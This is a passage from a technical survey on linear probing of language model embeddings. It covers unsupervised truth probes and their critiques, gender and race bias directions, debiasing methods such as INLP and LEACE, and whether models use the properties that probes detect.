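All of these probes learn from labels, so they can be fitted only to statements whose truth people already know. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to do without them. They turn each yes–no question into a contrast pair, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". To remove the effect of the words "Yes" and "No" themselves, they subtract the mean embedding of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and likewise for "No". A linear probe then gives the two texts probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ of being true, and they fit it by minimising the average of

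(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term penalizes inconsistency, since the two probabilities should add up to 1. A probe that always gave 0.5 would make this term 0, so the second term penalizes uncertainty and is small only when one of the probabilities is close to 0. With p⁺ = 0.9 and p⁻ = 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. With 0.5 for both, it is 0 + 0.25 = 0.25.

Across ten datasets and five models, the probe was 71.2% accurate, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers (adjusted for favouring one answer) and 83.7% for logistic regression trained with labels. Prompts that began with wrongly answered questions misled one model, UnifiedQA. Its own accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's went from 82.1% to 83.8%, so the probe wasn't just predicting the model's answer. The loss doesn't determine which side of the direction is "true", and Burns and colleagues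 report accuracy for the better of the two labellings.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the loss doesn't favour truth over any other yes–no property of the questions. Compare a perfect truth probe with a probe that gives "Yes" a probability of 1 if the question mentions an animal, and gives "No" a probability of 1 if it doesn't:

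| Question | Truth probe: p⁺, p⁻ | Animal probe: p⁺, p⁻ |
|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Are sharks birds? | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Is Oslo in Norway? | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Is Rome in Spain? | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |

In every row, each probe's probabilities add up to 1 and one of them is 0. Both probes therefore have a loss of exactly 0, although the animal probe is correct on only two of the four questions.

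The proof shows that such probes exist, but not that any of them is linear or that fitting will find them. If the embeddings recorded only whether the question mentions an animal, a linear probe would have to give "Yes" and "No" the same probability. To separate the two answers, it would need an embedding entry that combines whether the question mentions an animal with which answer is given, much as the colour of an Othello disc combines whose disc it is with whose turn it is.

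Experiments suggest that models compute such combinations. Farquhar and colleagues asked Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, whether film reviews were positive or negative, and added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each contrast pair. The accuracy of Burns and colleagues' method on the reviews fell to 50%. In many runs, which differed only in the probe's random starting point, the method separated banana from shed with 100% accuracy. When the prompt instead gave the opinion of an expert called Alice, the method predicted her opinion rather than the review's sentiment. The probe may not have detected an opinion as such, because it could have detected whether the word "positive" or "negative" in her opinion matched the one in the answer.

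The consistency condition may not have contributed much even where the method worked. Farquhar and colleagues found that the method made predictions similar to those of principal component analysis, which ignores consistency and takes the direction in which the differences between "Yes" and "No" texts vary most. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) explains that subtracting the means removes the most prominent difference within the pairs, but the next most prominent difference is not necessarily knowledge.

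Requiring more kinds of consistency would rule out the banana and shed features, but perhaps not the one for Alice's opinion. Representing what different people believe would help a model predict the text they write, and those beliefs can be as consistent as the truth. Burns has suggested that there would be few such features, so researchers could list them and identify the one that represents the model's own beliefs. Farquhar and colleagues expect many, covering political groups, cultures, superstitions and famous people. Neither side has counted them. Whether any of these features counts as the model's own belief also depends on criteria for belief, which probing doesn't supply.

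### Counting, arithmetic and instructions

Even a direction fitted with labels may separate true from false for only some kinds of statement. Poulis and colleagues varied the number of steps needed to check a statement while keeping the subject matter the same. Probes transferred well between single facts about cities, their negations and pairs of facts joined by "and". The researchers also tested statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list. If the list has only two cities, a model can check each one without counting, and a probe fitted to these statements was nearly perfect on them. On lists of five cities, the same probe had an AUC of 0.57, close to chance (0.5).

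A probe fitted to the five-city statements themselves reached 0.82, so their truth is still partly decodable, but not along the direction that works for two cities. Probes fitted this way did worse once the lists reached three cities, but hardly any worse with four or five, which suggests that the main obstacle is counting rather than length. However, Poulis and colleagues didn't check how often the models classified these statements correctly, so the 0.82 could reflect the model's errors as well as the probe's limits.

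Topic mattered less than the number of steps. At layer 25, a probe fitted to equations with one operation, such as 37 + 15 = 52, had an average AUC of 0.96 on the simple facts about cities. It did much worse on equations with two operations and worse still on those with three. Probes for simple facts became accurate in early to middle layers, while probes for arithmetic and counting did so only in much later layers, so a study of a single layer can overstate or understate how general a model's representation of truth is.

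The wording of the prompt also changes the direction. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before a simple fact and "Answer:" after it, the truth direction was almost orthogonal to the one for the bare statement. The question without "Answer:" barely changed the direction, and meaningless words followed by "Answer:" changed it less than the question and "Answer:" together. When both are present, the probe uses the embedding from the point where the model is about to answer, so the new direction may partly represent the coming answer. Marks and Tegmark had avoided this problem by fitting their probes at the end of the bare statement.

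### Choosing the right answer with one direction

A more practical test is to score possible answers to a question. In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) do this with a direction computed from 50 questions. For each question, they subtract the average embedding of the wrong answers from the embedding of the right answer, then average these differences to get the direction. For a new question, they choose the candidate that lies furthest along it.

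Compared with choosing the answer to which the model gave the highest probability, this raised the accuracy of Qwen 2.5 7B from 48% to 80% on ARC-Challenge, the science questions that Sahoo and colleagues also used. On TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions, it raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B from 28.7% to 80.4%. Subtracting the wrong answers was essential. Gemma 2 2B got 66.5% of the science questions right when Armstrong and colleagues did this, but only 27.6% when they instead subtracted the embedding of the question with no answer, because the resulting direction mostly recorded that an answer was present.

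Despite its title, the paper finds a different direction for each test. The cosine similarities between the directions for ARC-Challenge, TruthfulQA and a biology test were mostly below 0.17, and the highest was 0.31. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, a 2025 paper by Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues on the correctness of models' answers, had already made a similar claim.

Such low cosines exaggerate the difference between tasks, because an average over 50 examples is noisy in thousands of dimensions. For Llama 3.1 8B, Armstrong and colleagues report that the averaged difference is 11.2 times as long as σ, the typical spread of the individual differences in one dimension. In 4,096 dimensions, noise alone would give an average of 50 examples a length of about σ√(4,096/50), or 9σ. Noise then accounts for about 65% of the squared length, and two estimates of the same direction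 from separate sets of 50 questions would have a cosine of only about 0.35. The cosines between tasks in this model were at most 0.10, which is below 0.35, so the directions do seem to differ, but by less than a comparison with 1 would suggest.

Results on transfer between tests are less distorted. In three smaller models, the direction found on ARC-Challenge improved accuracy by 5 to 20 points on biology and by 7 to 22 on world history. It reduced accuracy by 11 to 27 points on HellaSwag, where the task is to pick the most natural continuation of a text. It also did not help when the models wrote their own answers. Using it to choose among five free-form answers to each trivia question gave 35.3% accuracy, compared with 36.0% for taking the model's first choice. Picking a correct answer whenever one was available would have given 46.7%.

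In models with 2 to 70 billion parameters, researchers have found a direction that separates true from false short factual statements. It works across topics and, from the middle layers on, for both affirmative and negated statements. Transfer fails when a statement takes several steps to check or when the format of the answer changes, so the evidence doesn't support a single direction for everything a model can get right.

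It is also unclear whether the direction represents truth or common belief. TruthfulQA can help test this because its questions have popular but false answers. On that benchmark, the direction fitted to science questions raised the smaller models' accuracy by 5 to 13 points, compared with 38 to 45 for a direction fitted to TruthfulQA. This gap is consistent with the science direction partly tracking common belief. But TruthfulQA's correct answers may also be worded more cautiously than its false ones, and a direction fitted to them could reflect that difference in wording. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to test popular misconceptions and little-known truths written in the same plain wording.

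## Gender and race bias as directions in the vector space

The text that language models learn from contains stereotypes as well as facts. Researchers have looked for traces of these stereotypes in embeddings since 2016, and they use the word "bias" for three different things:

- Projection: a word lies towards one end of a bias direction, for instance if "nurse" is nearer the "she" end of a line from "she" to "he".
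- Association: one set of words is closer than another to some third set, for instance if women's names are closer than men's to words about family.
- Unequal treatment: a system that uses the embeddings gives different results to people who differ only in gender or race, for instance if it recommends interviewing John but not Mary, who has the same résumé.

An embedding can be biased in one of these senses and not in another, and only the third directly concerns what happens to people.

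### From word pairs to a gender direction

Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, studied word2vec embeddings with 300 entries, trained on Google News and scaled to length 1. Subtracting "she" from "he" already gives a rough gender direction, but any single pair has quirks. "Man", for example, is also a verb ("man the station") and an exclamation. They therefore used ten pairs, including he/she, man/woman, John/Mary and father/mother, and computed the difference d_i for each. The gender direction g is the vector of length 1 that maximises

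Σ (g · d_i)²

If three pairs have the differences (1, 0.2), (1, −0.1) and (1, −0.1), the best g is (1, 0), which accounts for 3/3.06, or 98%, of their total squared length. In the real embeddings, one direction explained most of the variance in the ten differences, far more than any single direction would for ten random vectors.

A word's bias is its projection w · g, with male words on the positive side. Across 327 occupations, the average absolute projection was 0.08. Bolukbasi and colleagues take this as confirmation that many occupations have a substantial gender component, but random vectors in 300 dimensions would average about 0.05. Another group found an average of 0.03 for ELMo, which Hossain, Haque and colleagues (2025) cite in *Exploring and Mitigating Gender Bias in Encoder-Based Transformer Models* as a sign of lower bias. The two figures are hard to compare because the average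 for random vectors depends on the number of dimensions, and for ELMo's 1,024 it would be about 0.025.

The order of the occupations is better evidence than the size of the projections. The occupations nearest the "she" end of the line from "she" to "he" were homemaker, nurse and receptionist, and those nearest the "he" end included maestro, skipper and philosopher. The projections had a rank correlation of 0.51 with crowd workers' ratings of how stereotyped each occupation was, and of 0.81 with the projections in GloVe embeddings trained on web pages, and random components would produce neither correlation.

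Bolukbasi and colleagues then edit the embeddings in two steps. The first, neutralising, removes the gender component from words that should have none, such as "nurse" and "babysit", and rescales the result to length 1:

w → (w − (w · g) g) / ‖w − (w · g) g‖

The second, equalising, applies to pairs such as grandmother and grandfather, which should differ only in gender. It replaces the parts of the two vectors perpendicular to g with their average, ν. It then sets their components along g to plus and minus √(1 − ‖ν‖²), which keeps both vectors at length 1.

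For example, let g be (1, 0, 0) and take these invented embeddings:

- "babysit" (−0.28, 0.96, 0)
- "grandmother" (−0.6, 0.8, 0)
- "grandfather" (0.6, 0, 0.8)

Neutralising turns "babysit" into (0, 1, 0). Its dot product is still 0.8 with "grandmother" and 0 with "grandfather", so the association with women remains. Equalising changes the grandparents to (−0.82, 0.4, 0.4) and (0.82, 0.4, 0.4), which gives "babysit" a dot product of 0.4 with both. But if the third entry recorded the use of "grandfather" as a verb, as in grandfathering a regulation, equalising would also have given half of that meaning to "grandmother". Bolukbasi and colleagues acknowledge this drawback and offer a softer version of the method that preserves more of the original embedding.

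### The dispute over "programmer"

The paper's title comes from the analogy query "man is to computer programmer as woman is to x", for which the embeddings return "homemaker". Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2020), in *Fair Is Better than Sensational*, replied that such queries usually exclude the input words from the possible answers, so "computer programmer" could not have been returned whatever the embeddings were like. Without this restriction, they argue, the embeddings may return the input word, as in "man is to doctor as woman is to doctor".

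Excluding the question's own words from the possible answers can produce a stereotyped answer even if the word in the question has no gender bias. Suppose "programmer" is at (0, 1), "homemaker" at (−0.6, 0.8) and "engineer" at (0.6, 0.8), and the step from "man" to "woman" is (−0.2, 0). Adding the step to "programmer" gives (−0.2, 1), whose cosine is 0.98 with "programmer", 0.90 with "homemaker" and 0.67 with "engineer". If we exclude "programmer", the answer is "homemaker". This reflects the positions of "homemaker" and "engineer", since "programmer" itself is exactly neutral.

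Bolukbasi and colleagues also searched for pairs of words whose difference is nearly parallel to "she" minus "he". This search can't return "she is to doctor as he is to doctor" either, because the difference between a word and itself is zero, which has no direction. The search produced 150 pairs. At least half the crowd workers judged 72 of them to be appropriate, such as queen and king, and 29 to be stereotyped, such as nurse and surgeon.

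Nissim and colleagues accept that embeddings contain human biases, but argue that analogies measure them badly, exaggerating some and perhaps hiding others. The rules of the analogy search explain why it has to return two different words, but not why "nurse" is on the "she" side and "surgeon" on the "he" side. The projections of the 327 occupations don't depend on analogy queries.

### The association test

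The second kind of bias doesn't require a gender direction. Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, adapted a psychological experiment, the Implicit Association Test, which measures how quickly people pair categories such as flowers and pleasant words. In place of reaction times, they used cosines between GloVe embeddings. For a word w and two sets of attribute words, A (pleasant) and B (unpleasant), the association is

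s(w) = (average cosine of w with the words in A) − (average cosine of w with the words in B)

The test compares two sets of target words, X (flowers) and Y (insects), by the effect size

d = (average s over X − average s over Y) / (standard deviation of s over X and Y together)

Here is a small case, in which (1, 0) is the only pleasant word and (0, 1) the only unpleasant one:

- "rose" (0.96, 0.28), s = 0.68
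- "lily" (0.8, 0.6), s = 0.2
- "wasp" (0.6, 0.8), s = −0.2
- "flea" (0.28, 0.96), s = −0.68

The averages are 0.44 for the flowers and −0.44 for the insects, and the standard deviation is 0.50, so d = 0.88/0.50, or about 1.76. The test gets a p-value by reassigning the words to the two sets at random. There are six ways to choose two of the four words as "flowers", and only the original grouping gives a difference this large, so p is 1/6.

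The largest possible d is 2. If every s were a hundred times smaller, d would still be 1.76, because it measures how little the two sets overlap and not how strong the associations are. These are the main results for pleasant and unpleasant words:

| Targets | Effect size in people | Effect size in GloVe |
|---|---|---|
| Flowers and insects | 1.35 | 1.50 |
| Musical instruments and weapons | 1.66 | 1.53 |
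| European American and African American names | 1.17 | 1.41 |

The researchers note that the two columns aren't directly comparable, because an embedding has no equivalent of variation between people. They also found that the embeddings associated women more with family than with careers, and more with the arts than with science or mathematics.

They then tested names from a field experiment in which economists sent employers nearly 5,000 résumés that were identical except for the candidate's name. Candidates with European American names were 50% more likely to be offered an interview. In GloVe, the same names were closer to pleasant words, with an effect size of 1.50, or 1.28 with a shorter list of attribute words. The researchers treat closeness to pleasant words as a stand-in for an interview invitation. The test shows that the names employers favoured also had more pleasant associations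 in the texts GloVe was trained on, but it did not measure hiring decisions made with GloVe.

The choice of words can also determine the result. If X and Y contain one word each, the difference between their associations is always twice the standard deviation, so d is 2 or −2 however similar the words are. *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations* (Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst, 2019) uses one-word sets to show how easily a researcher could get a chosen result. In one example, "door" is more male than "curtain" if "masculine" and "feminine" represent gender, but more female if "man" and "woman" do.

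This is less of a problem for the original test, which used lists of about 25 flowers and 25 insects from earlier psychological studies. But scores vary with longer lists too. In *Exploring Gender Bias Beyond Occupational Titles*, Sabir and Sharma (2025) computed the association between pronouns and occupations in word2vec, without dividing by the standard deviation. The result was 0.155, 0.274 or 0.393, depending on which of three datasets supplied the words. A score therefore depends on the word list as well as the embedding, so two embeddings can be compared only on the same list.

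### Why deleting the direction is not enough

Suppose the first coordinate of these embeddings is the gender direction:

- "nurse" (−0.4, 0.9)
- "receptionist" (−0.5, 0.8)
- "engineer" (0.4, −0.9)
- "captain" (0.5, −0.8)

Deleting the first coordinate leaves 0.9, 0.8, −0.9 and −0.8. The words no longer have a gender projection, but the remaining coordinate still separates the two words that were on the female side from the two on the male side.

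Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, found the same pattern in real embeddings. They took the 500 most biased words on each side of the original gender direction and used an algorithm to sort the debiased vectors into two clusters, without labels for the direction of bias. After neutralising and equalising, the clusters matched the original division for 92.5% of the words, compared with 99.9% before debiasing. For GN-GloVe, a version of GloVe whose training confines gender to particular coordinates, the match was 85.6%, compared with 100% for ordinary GloVe. Guessing would give about 50%.

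Debiasing had looked more successful because the researchers measured it along the direction they had deleted. Once a word is neutral, its projection on g is 0 by construction. Bolukbasi and colleagues' measure of indirect bias, the share of the similarity between two words that comes from g, must also be 0 for any two neutral words, even if they are still close together. Before debiasing, this share was 67% for "receptionist" and "softball". After debiasing, "receptionist" dropped out of the five occupations closest to softball (as opposed to football), but "bookkeeper" stayed.

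The remaining clusters may reflect something other than prejudice. In the four-word example, the second coordinate could record whether a job involves looking after people or operating machinery. Deleting every coordinate that correlates with gender would remove this information too. Later erasure algorithms delete more directions, until no linear probe can recover gender, so they risk removing more legitimate information.

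### Embedding scores and system behaviour

Whether the remaining information matters depends on how a system uses the embeddings. A program that ranked the four occupations by their second coordinate would give the same ranking before and after debiasing, while one that used only the first coordinate could no longer tell them apart. Which coordinate a program will use can't be determined from the average projection or the association score.

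In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2021) trained hundreds of models on embeddings with different association scores to test whether the scores predict the models' biases. The models either worked out which noun a pronoun refers to or detected hate speech, in English or Spanish. The researchers found no correlation between the scores and the models' biases that held across tasks and languages. A low score is therefore poor evidence that a system built on the embeddings will treat people equally.

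One alternative is to measure bias in a model's output. Hossain and colleagues hid words such as "he" and "she" in sentences about professions and compared the probabilities BERT gave them. They then continued BERT's training on text balanced by swapping male and female words. For BERT base, the bias score for "he" and "she" fell from 1.27 to 0.08. This approach doesn't depend on finding the right direction, but the extra training balances the same predictions that the score measures, so the improvement may not carry over to other tasks.

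### Race and gender directions in hiring tests

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, gave language models résumés that differed only in signs of the candidate's race or gender, such as the name, and asked whether to interview the person. Every prompt included an instruction against bias. With simple prompts, the four open models treated the groups almost equally. When the prompts also included the company's name, location and a description of its culture, the racial gap in interview rates rose from 2 to 11 percentage points in Mistral Small 24B. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had gaps of 6 to 9 points when the prompt described Meta.

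The gaps consistently favoured Black and female candidates. For race, this is the opposite of what GloVe's name associations would suggest, which is another reason not to infer a system's decisions from associations in web text. The cause is unclear. Removing phrases about diversity from Meta's description left the gaps at a similar size, and the models' written reasoning never mentioned race or gender, even for the 63 résumés where changing the candidate's demographics changed Claude 4 Sonnet's decision.

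Karvonen and Marks then edited the embeddings inside the four open models. At each layer, they computed the difference of means between texts about the two groups, using a separate set of artificial examples. After adjusting for how much each entry normally varies, they scaled it to a direction u of length 1. They then changed each token's embedding v to

v − (v · u − b) u

where b is halfway between the two groups' average projections on u. They did this for both race and gender, at every token and every layer.

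Suppose the average embeddings for Black and White candidates have projections of 52 and 50 on u. Then b is 51, and the edit gives every embedding a projection of 51. The 2016 version of neutralising would set every projection to 0, moving the embeddings by about 50 to remove a difference of 2. In early experiments, setting the projections to 0 severely impaired the Gemma 3 models, whose embeddings are unusually long.

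With the edit, the gaps were below 2.5 points in all the tests and typically below 1. The edit also worked on anonymised résumés that suggested race only through membership of an alumni network, either for a historically Black college (Howard or Morehouse) or a predominantly White one (Georgetown or Emory). Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by between 0.1 points for Mistral Small and 3.7 for Gemma 3 12B.

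These results are compatible with those of Gonen and Goldberg, because Karvonen and Marks tested hiring decisions, not whether race could still be decoded. They say they weren't trying to remove every association with gender or race. Their prompts typically lacked detailed job descriptions and covered only two racial groups and two genders, so the tests only partly resemble real hiring.

The edit may also work less well in other settings. In *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, Nguyen and Tan (2025) studied two smaller models using made-up university and job applicants. Gemma 2B admitted 26% more White than Black applicants, so the favoured group depends on the model and the task. Instructions sometimes made bias worse, as when telling Gemma not to discriminate raised its bias score for hiring by 137%.

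Instead of comparing averages, Nguyen and Tan searched for a subspace that controls the effect of race on the decision. If H(s) and H(t) are the embeddings for two applicants, they replace H(t) with

P⊥ H(t) + P H(s)

where P projects onto the subspace and P⊥ onto everything at right angles to it. They choose the subspace so that this swap changes the model's decision in the same way as giving applicant t the name of applicant s. The best results for Gemma came from a subspace with 500 of the model's 2,048 dimensions, which is a long way from a single direction.

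Replacing each applicant's component in this subspace with the average over all races reduced Gemma's bias by 37–57%. Using a subspace found on admissions also reduced bias in hiring, but this could fail when the prompt had a different format or stated the applicant's race. Karvonen and Marks found directions that transferred better, possibly because they used larger models, found the directions differently, or edited every layer and token. The two studies differ in too many ways to tell which of these differences matters.

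### Explicit cues and grammatical gender

A contextual embedding can in principle correct a stereotype. In "De vrouw is een loodgieter", Dutch for "The woman is a plumber", the embedding of "loodgieter" could reflect that this plumber is a woman. Klein, Manna and Vanmassenhove (2026), in *Is She Even Relevant?*, tested this on a BERT model they trained on 508 Dutch books. They fitted a linear classifier to separate male words from female ones, such as "koning" (king) from "koningin" (queen), and used its weights as the gender direction. They checked whether the profession's embedding fell on the same side as the subject of the sentence.

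It did so in 82.5% of sentences where the subject's gender matched that of most people in the profession, and in 43.7% of the others. Word endings accounted for much of the success with female subjects. When the sentence was about a woman in a mostly male profession, the embedding fell on the female side 83% of the time if the noun had a female ending, but only 9% of the time if it didn't.

The results for nouns without a female ending are even more striking when arranged by profession. The reported accuracies imply that the embedding fell on the female side in these shares of sentences:

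| Profession | Subject is a man | Subject is a woman |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly men | 7% | 9% |
| Mostly women | 60% | 60% |

Changing the subject from a man to a woman made almost no difference. Most professions held mainly by women fell on the female side even when the subject was a man, so the results don't fit a simple tendency to treat everyone as male.

However, the subject might shift the projection without moving it to the other side. The model could also keep the person's gender in the embedding of "vrouw", or along a different direction, and still use it. Klein and colleagues didn't test the model's performance on any task, so the results don't show that it ignores the cue when making predictions. The model is also weak by BERT's standards, as it was trained on about 26 million words, compared with 3.3 billion for the original.

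A direction fitted to pairs such as "koning" and "koningin" can mix social gender with grammatical marking, as Klein and colleagues acknowledge. The problem is greater in Spanish and French, where every noun has a grammatical gender. Spanish "luna" (moon) is feminine, but its position on a gender direction need not reflect any belief about women. Suppose the first coordinate is grammatical gender and the direction fitted to words for women and men is (0.6, 0.8). If "luna" is at (1, 0), its projection on that direction is 0.6, entirely from grammar.

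Xiao and Li (2026), in *Estimating Grammatical Gender Directions in Contextual Embeddings under Controlled and Natural Contexts*, tried to separate grammatical gender from social gender. They collected nearly 6,000 nouns for inanimate things in each language and used the difference between the mean embeddings of masculine and feminine nouns as the grammatical gender direction. They then removed this direction from all embeddings and measured two gaps along the social gender direction. The gap between masculine and feminine inanimate nouns should disappear, but the gap between words such as "actor" and "actriz" should remain, because those words refer to men and women.

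With BETO, a Spanish version of BERT, the first gap shrank by 98%, while 92% of the second remained. With the French model CamemBERT, the figures were 99% and 78%. These results are for nouns in short template sentences. The difference of means balanced the two goals better than a fitted classifier did, on average across all the models and conditions.

Grammatical and social gender therefore seem largely separable in these models. But "actor" refers to a man and "actriz" to a woman, so the gap that remains between them after removing the grammatical component isn't itself a stereotype. To measure stereotypes, researchers would still have to compare different occupations with that component removed.

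### Prejudice, occupational statistics or both

"Nurse" could lie on the female side because most nurses are women or because people think of nursing as women's work. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues found evidence for the first explanation. The same kind of measurement that reproduced people's biases also recovered the proportion of women in different occupations, as reported in US government statistics. The published version of their paper, *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan), describes text as containing accurate imprints of historic biases.

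However, text does not mention things in proportion to how common they are. Bolukbasi and colleagues point out that "male nurse" is several times more common than "female nurse", presumably because writers tend to leave out what readers already assume. Counting these phrases would make nursing look like a male profession. Word2vec still places "nurse" nearer to "she" than to "he", because its vectors depend on all the contexts in which the word appears.

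The results for names are harder to explain by occupational statistics, which don't make a name pleasant or unpleasant. They are better evidence of prejudice in the text, but they don't prove that writers disliked the names. If some names appeared more often in news stories about crime, for example, they would move towards unpleasant words even if every story were accurate. The selection of stories could itself be prejudiced, but the embeddings wouldn't show that.

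For occupations, the existing comparisons mostly can't separate the two explanations. The crowd workers' stereotype ratings probably follow employment to some extent, so a correlation with the ratings is also indirect evidence of a correlation with employment. Klein and colleagues labelled a profession stereotypically female if more than half the people in it were women, so their "stereotype" is an employment statistic. *A Survey on Bias and Fairness in Natural Language Processing* (Bansal, 2022) describes embeddings trained on text from a hundred years, in which measured bias changed along with the women's movement of the 1960s and 1970s. But women's employment and attitudes towards women both changed in that period. A better test would use occupations for which public belief about the share of women differs from the actual share, and check whether the projections follow the belief or the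 actual share.

Even a clear answer wouldn't settle which associations to remove. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues define prejudice as harmful bias and argue that people can identify it only by its consequences, so no algorithm can find it from the vectors alone. In Princeton Engineering's *Biased bots*, Narayanan recommends treating biases as part of language and deciding explicitly which are acceptable, instead of trying to eliminate them. An association between computer science and men might help a model predict the next word of a news story. But Bolukbasi and colleagues imagine a search engine that uses the same association to rank the web pages of computer science doctoral students. If two pages differed only in the student's name, the engine would rank John's above Mary's, which would be unfair even if the embeddings exactly reflected the share of women in the field.

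## Whether the model uses what a probe finds

A language model can encode a property that its training never required. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They trained some networks only on sentences with the main verb in the past tense, so tense couldn't help tell the answers apart. They trained other networks on the same number of ordinary examples, then probed the sentence embeddings of both groups for tense.

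In one type of network, the tense probe was 82.9% accurate after ordinary training and 82.8% after training on the past tense alone, compared with 50% for guessing. Results were similar for probes of whether the subject and object were singular or plural, and no restricted network scored more than 2.7 points below its ordinary counterpart. Much of the information came from the GloVe vectors the networks started with. With random starting vectors, tense accuracy was only about 63%, but still nearly the same for both kinds of training.

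Ravichander and colleagues also trained networks on artificial strings for a task that depended only on the first letters. They inserted the letter "c" at random places in half the strings. A probe could detect the "c" well above chance, though less well in smaller networks, which may have less room for irrelevant information. None of these networks was a transformer, but the results still show that decoding a property from a network doesn't prove that the network needs it.

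### Four properties that can come apart

Claims that a model "uses" a property can mean several things, and researchers test them in different ways:

- Decodable: a probe can predict the property from the embeddings.
- Necessary: removing the property from the embeddings makes the output worse.
- Able to change the output: pushing the embeddings along some direction changes the output as if the property had changed.
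- Used in normal running: when the property differs between ordinary inputs, that difference affects the output by way of these embeddings.

Suppose a model has to continue "The dogs" with "run" and "The dog" with "runs". Its embedding has four entries, (1, 1, 1, 0) for a plural subject and (−1, −1, −1, 0) for a singular one. The later layers compute the score

s = h₁ + h₂ + 4h₄

and output "run" if s is positive and "runs" if it is negative. Normally, s is 2 for plural subjects and −2 for singular ones.

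A probe can decode the third entry, but the later layers don't use it. The model uses the first entry but doesn't need it, because if we set it to 0, the model still gets the right answer from the second. Its answers get worse only if we remove both. The fourth entry is always 0, so a probe can learn nothing from it and it doesn't affect the model's normal output. Yet setting it to 1 after "The dog" raises the score from −2 to 2, and the model outputs "run".

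### Erasing a property step by step

To test whether a property is necessary, researchers erase it from the embeddings and check what happens to the output. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced a method called iterative nullspace projection (INLP):

1. Fit a linear classifier to predict the property.
2. Remove every embedding's component along the classifier's direction, or along all its directions if the property has several values.
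3. Fit a new classifier to the changed embeddings and remove its directions too.
4. Stop when no linear classifier does better than always guessing the most common label.

In the earlier example of a truth direction, an unrelated feature also added or subtracted (2, 2). The true statements were at (3, 2) and (−1, −2), the false ones were at (1, 2) and (−3, −2), and the best classifier had the direction (1, −1). Removing that direction moves the true statements to (2.5, 2.5) and (−1.5, −1.5) and the false ones to (1.5, 1.5) and (−2.5, −2.5). A new classifier can still label three of the four correctly by calling a statement true only if both entries exceed 2. The next round therefore removes (1, 1), which moves all four statements to (0, 0) and erases the unrelated feature along with truth.

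According to *LEACE* (2023), Kumar, Tan and Sharma showed in 2022, in theory and in experiments, that INLP unnecessarily damages useful parts of an embedding in this way. A classifier can also rely on features that correlate with the property, such as a word's position when the property is its grammatical role, and INLP then removes those features too.

Belrose and colleagues designed LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) to remove a concept while changing the embeddings as little as possible. They prove that no linear predictor can beat a constant guess if and only if all classes have the same mean embedding. Equal means are sufficient because a linear predictor's average output for a class equals its output at the class mean, so every class gets the same average output. If the loss is convex, as cross-entropy is, the predictor's average loss over a class is at least the loss at that average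 output. Always giving that output would therefore do at least as well as the predictor.

LEACE makes the means equal while changing the embeddings as little as possible, measured by the average squared distance. For a property with two values, its formula reduces to

x → x − [δᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ) / (δᵀΣ⁻¹δ)] δ

where δ is the difference between the two class means, μ is the overall mean and Σ is the covariance matrix. The part in square brackets is a single number, so LEACE moves every embedding along δ, by an amount that depends on the embedding. The inverse of Σ corrects for correlations between entries.

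In the example, δ is (2, 0), and the formula sends (x₁, x₂) to (x₂, x₂). One true and one false statement end up at (2, 2), and the other two at (−2, −2), so the formula removes truth and leaves the unrelated feature intact. Setting the first entry to 0 would also make the means equal, but it would remove half of the unrelated feature, and the average squared change would be 5 instead of 1.

To erase parts of speech from BERT's embeddings, INLP removed 360 dimensions in 20 rounds, and a linear classifier could still do better than guessing the most common tag. LEACE removed only 17 dimensions. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) found in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* that a single projection based on class means hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP, and changed the nearest neighbours of fewer words.

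### What the guarantee leaves out

Suppose an embedding has one entry, which is −1 or 1 for class A and −2 or 2 for class B. Both classes have a mean of 0, so LEACE changes nothing. No threshold on the value separates the classes, but a threshold of 1.5 on its absolute value does. The feed-forward part of a transformer layer can compute absolute values, so later layers could still use the property.

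The guarantee doesn't cover accuracy either, because accuracy isn't a convex loss. If we call every value above 1.5 class B and everything else class A, we get three of the four cases right. Logistic regression wouldn't find this rule, because a constant guess gives the lowest loss it can reach.

Ravfogel and colleagues applied 35 rounds of INLP to GloVe embeddings. A linear classifier's accuracy at distinguishing male-biased from female-biased words fell from 100% to 49.3%, but a neural network with one hidden layer still reached 85.0%.

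A property can also survive within groups. Suppose, after erasure, the embeddings of eight people have these values:

| | Nurses | Engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 1, 1, 1 | −3 |
| Men | 3 | −1, −1, −1 |

Women and men both average 0, so gender is linearly erased. But among the nurses, the man is at 3 and the women are at 1, so anyone who knows a person's profession can tell their gender from this number.

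He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, prove that this is unavoidable when a property is associated with what the embeddings are meant to predict. An eraser can't equalise the means both overall and within each group unless it also removes the linear signal for the prediction. They tested LEACE on image models and found information left within groups in all four general-purpose models. They also note that LEACE guarantees equal means only on the data used to fit it.

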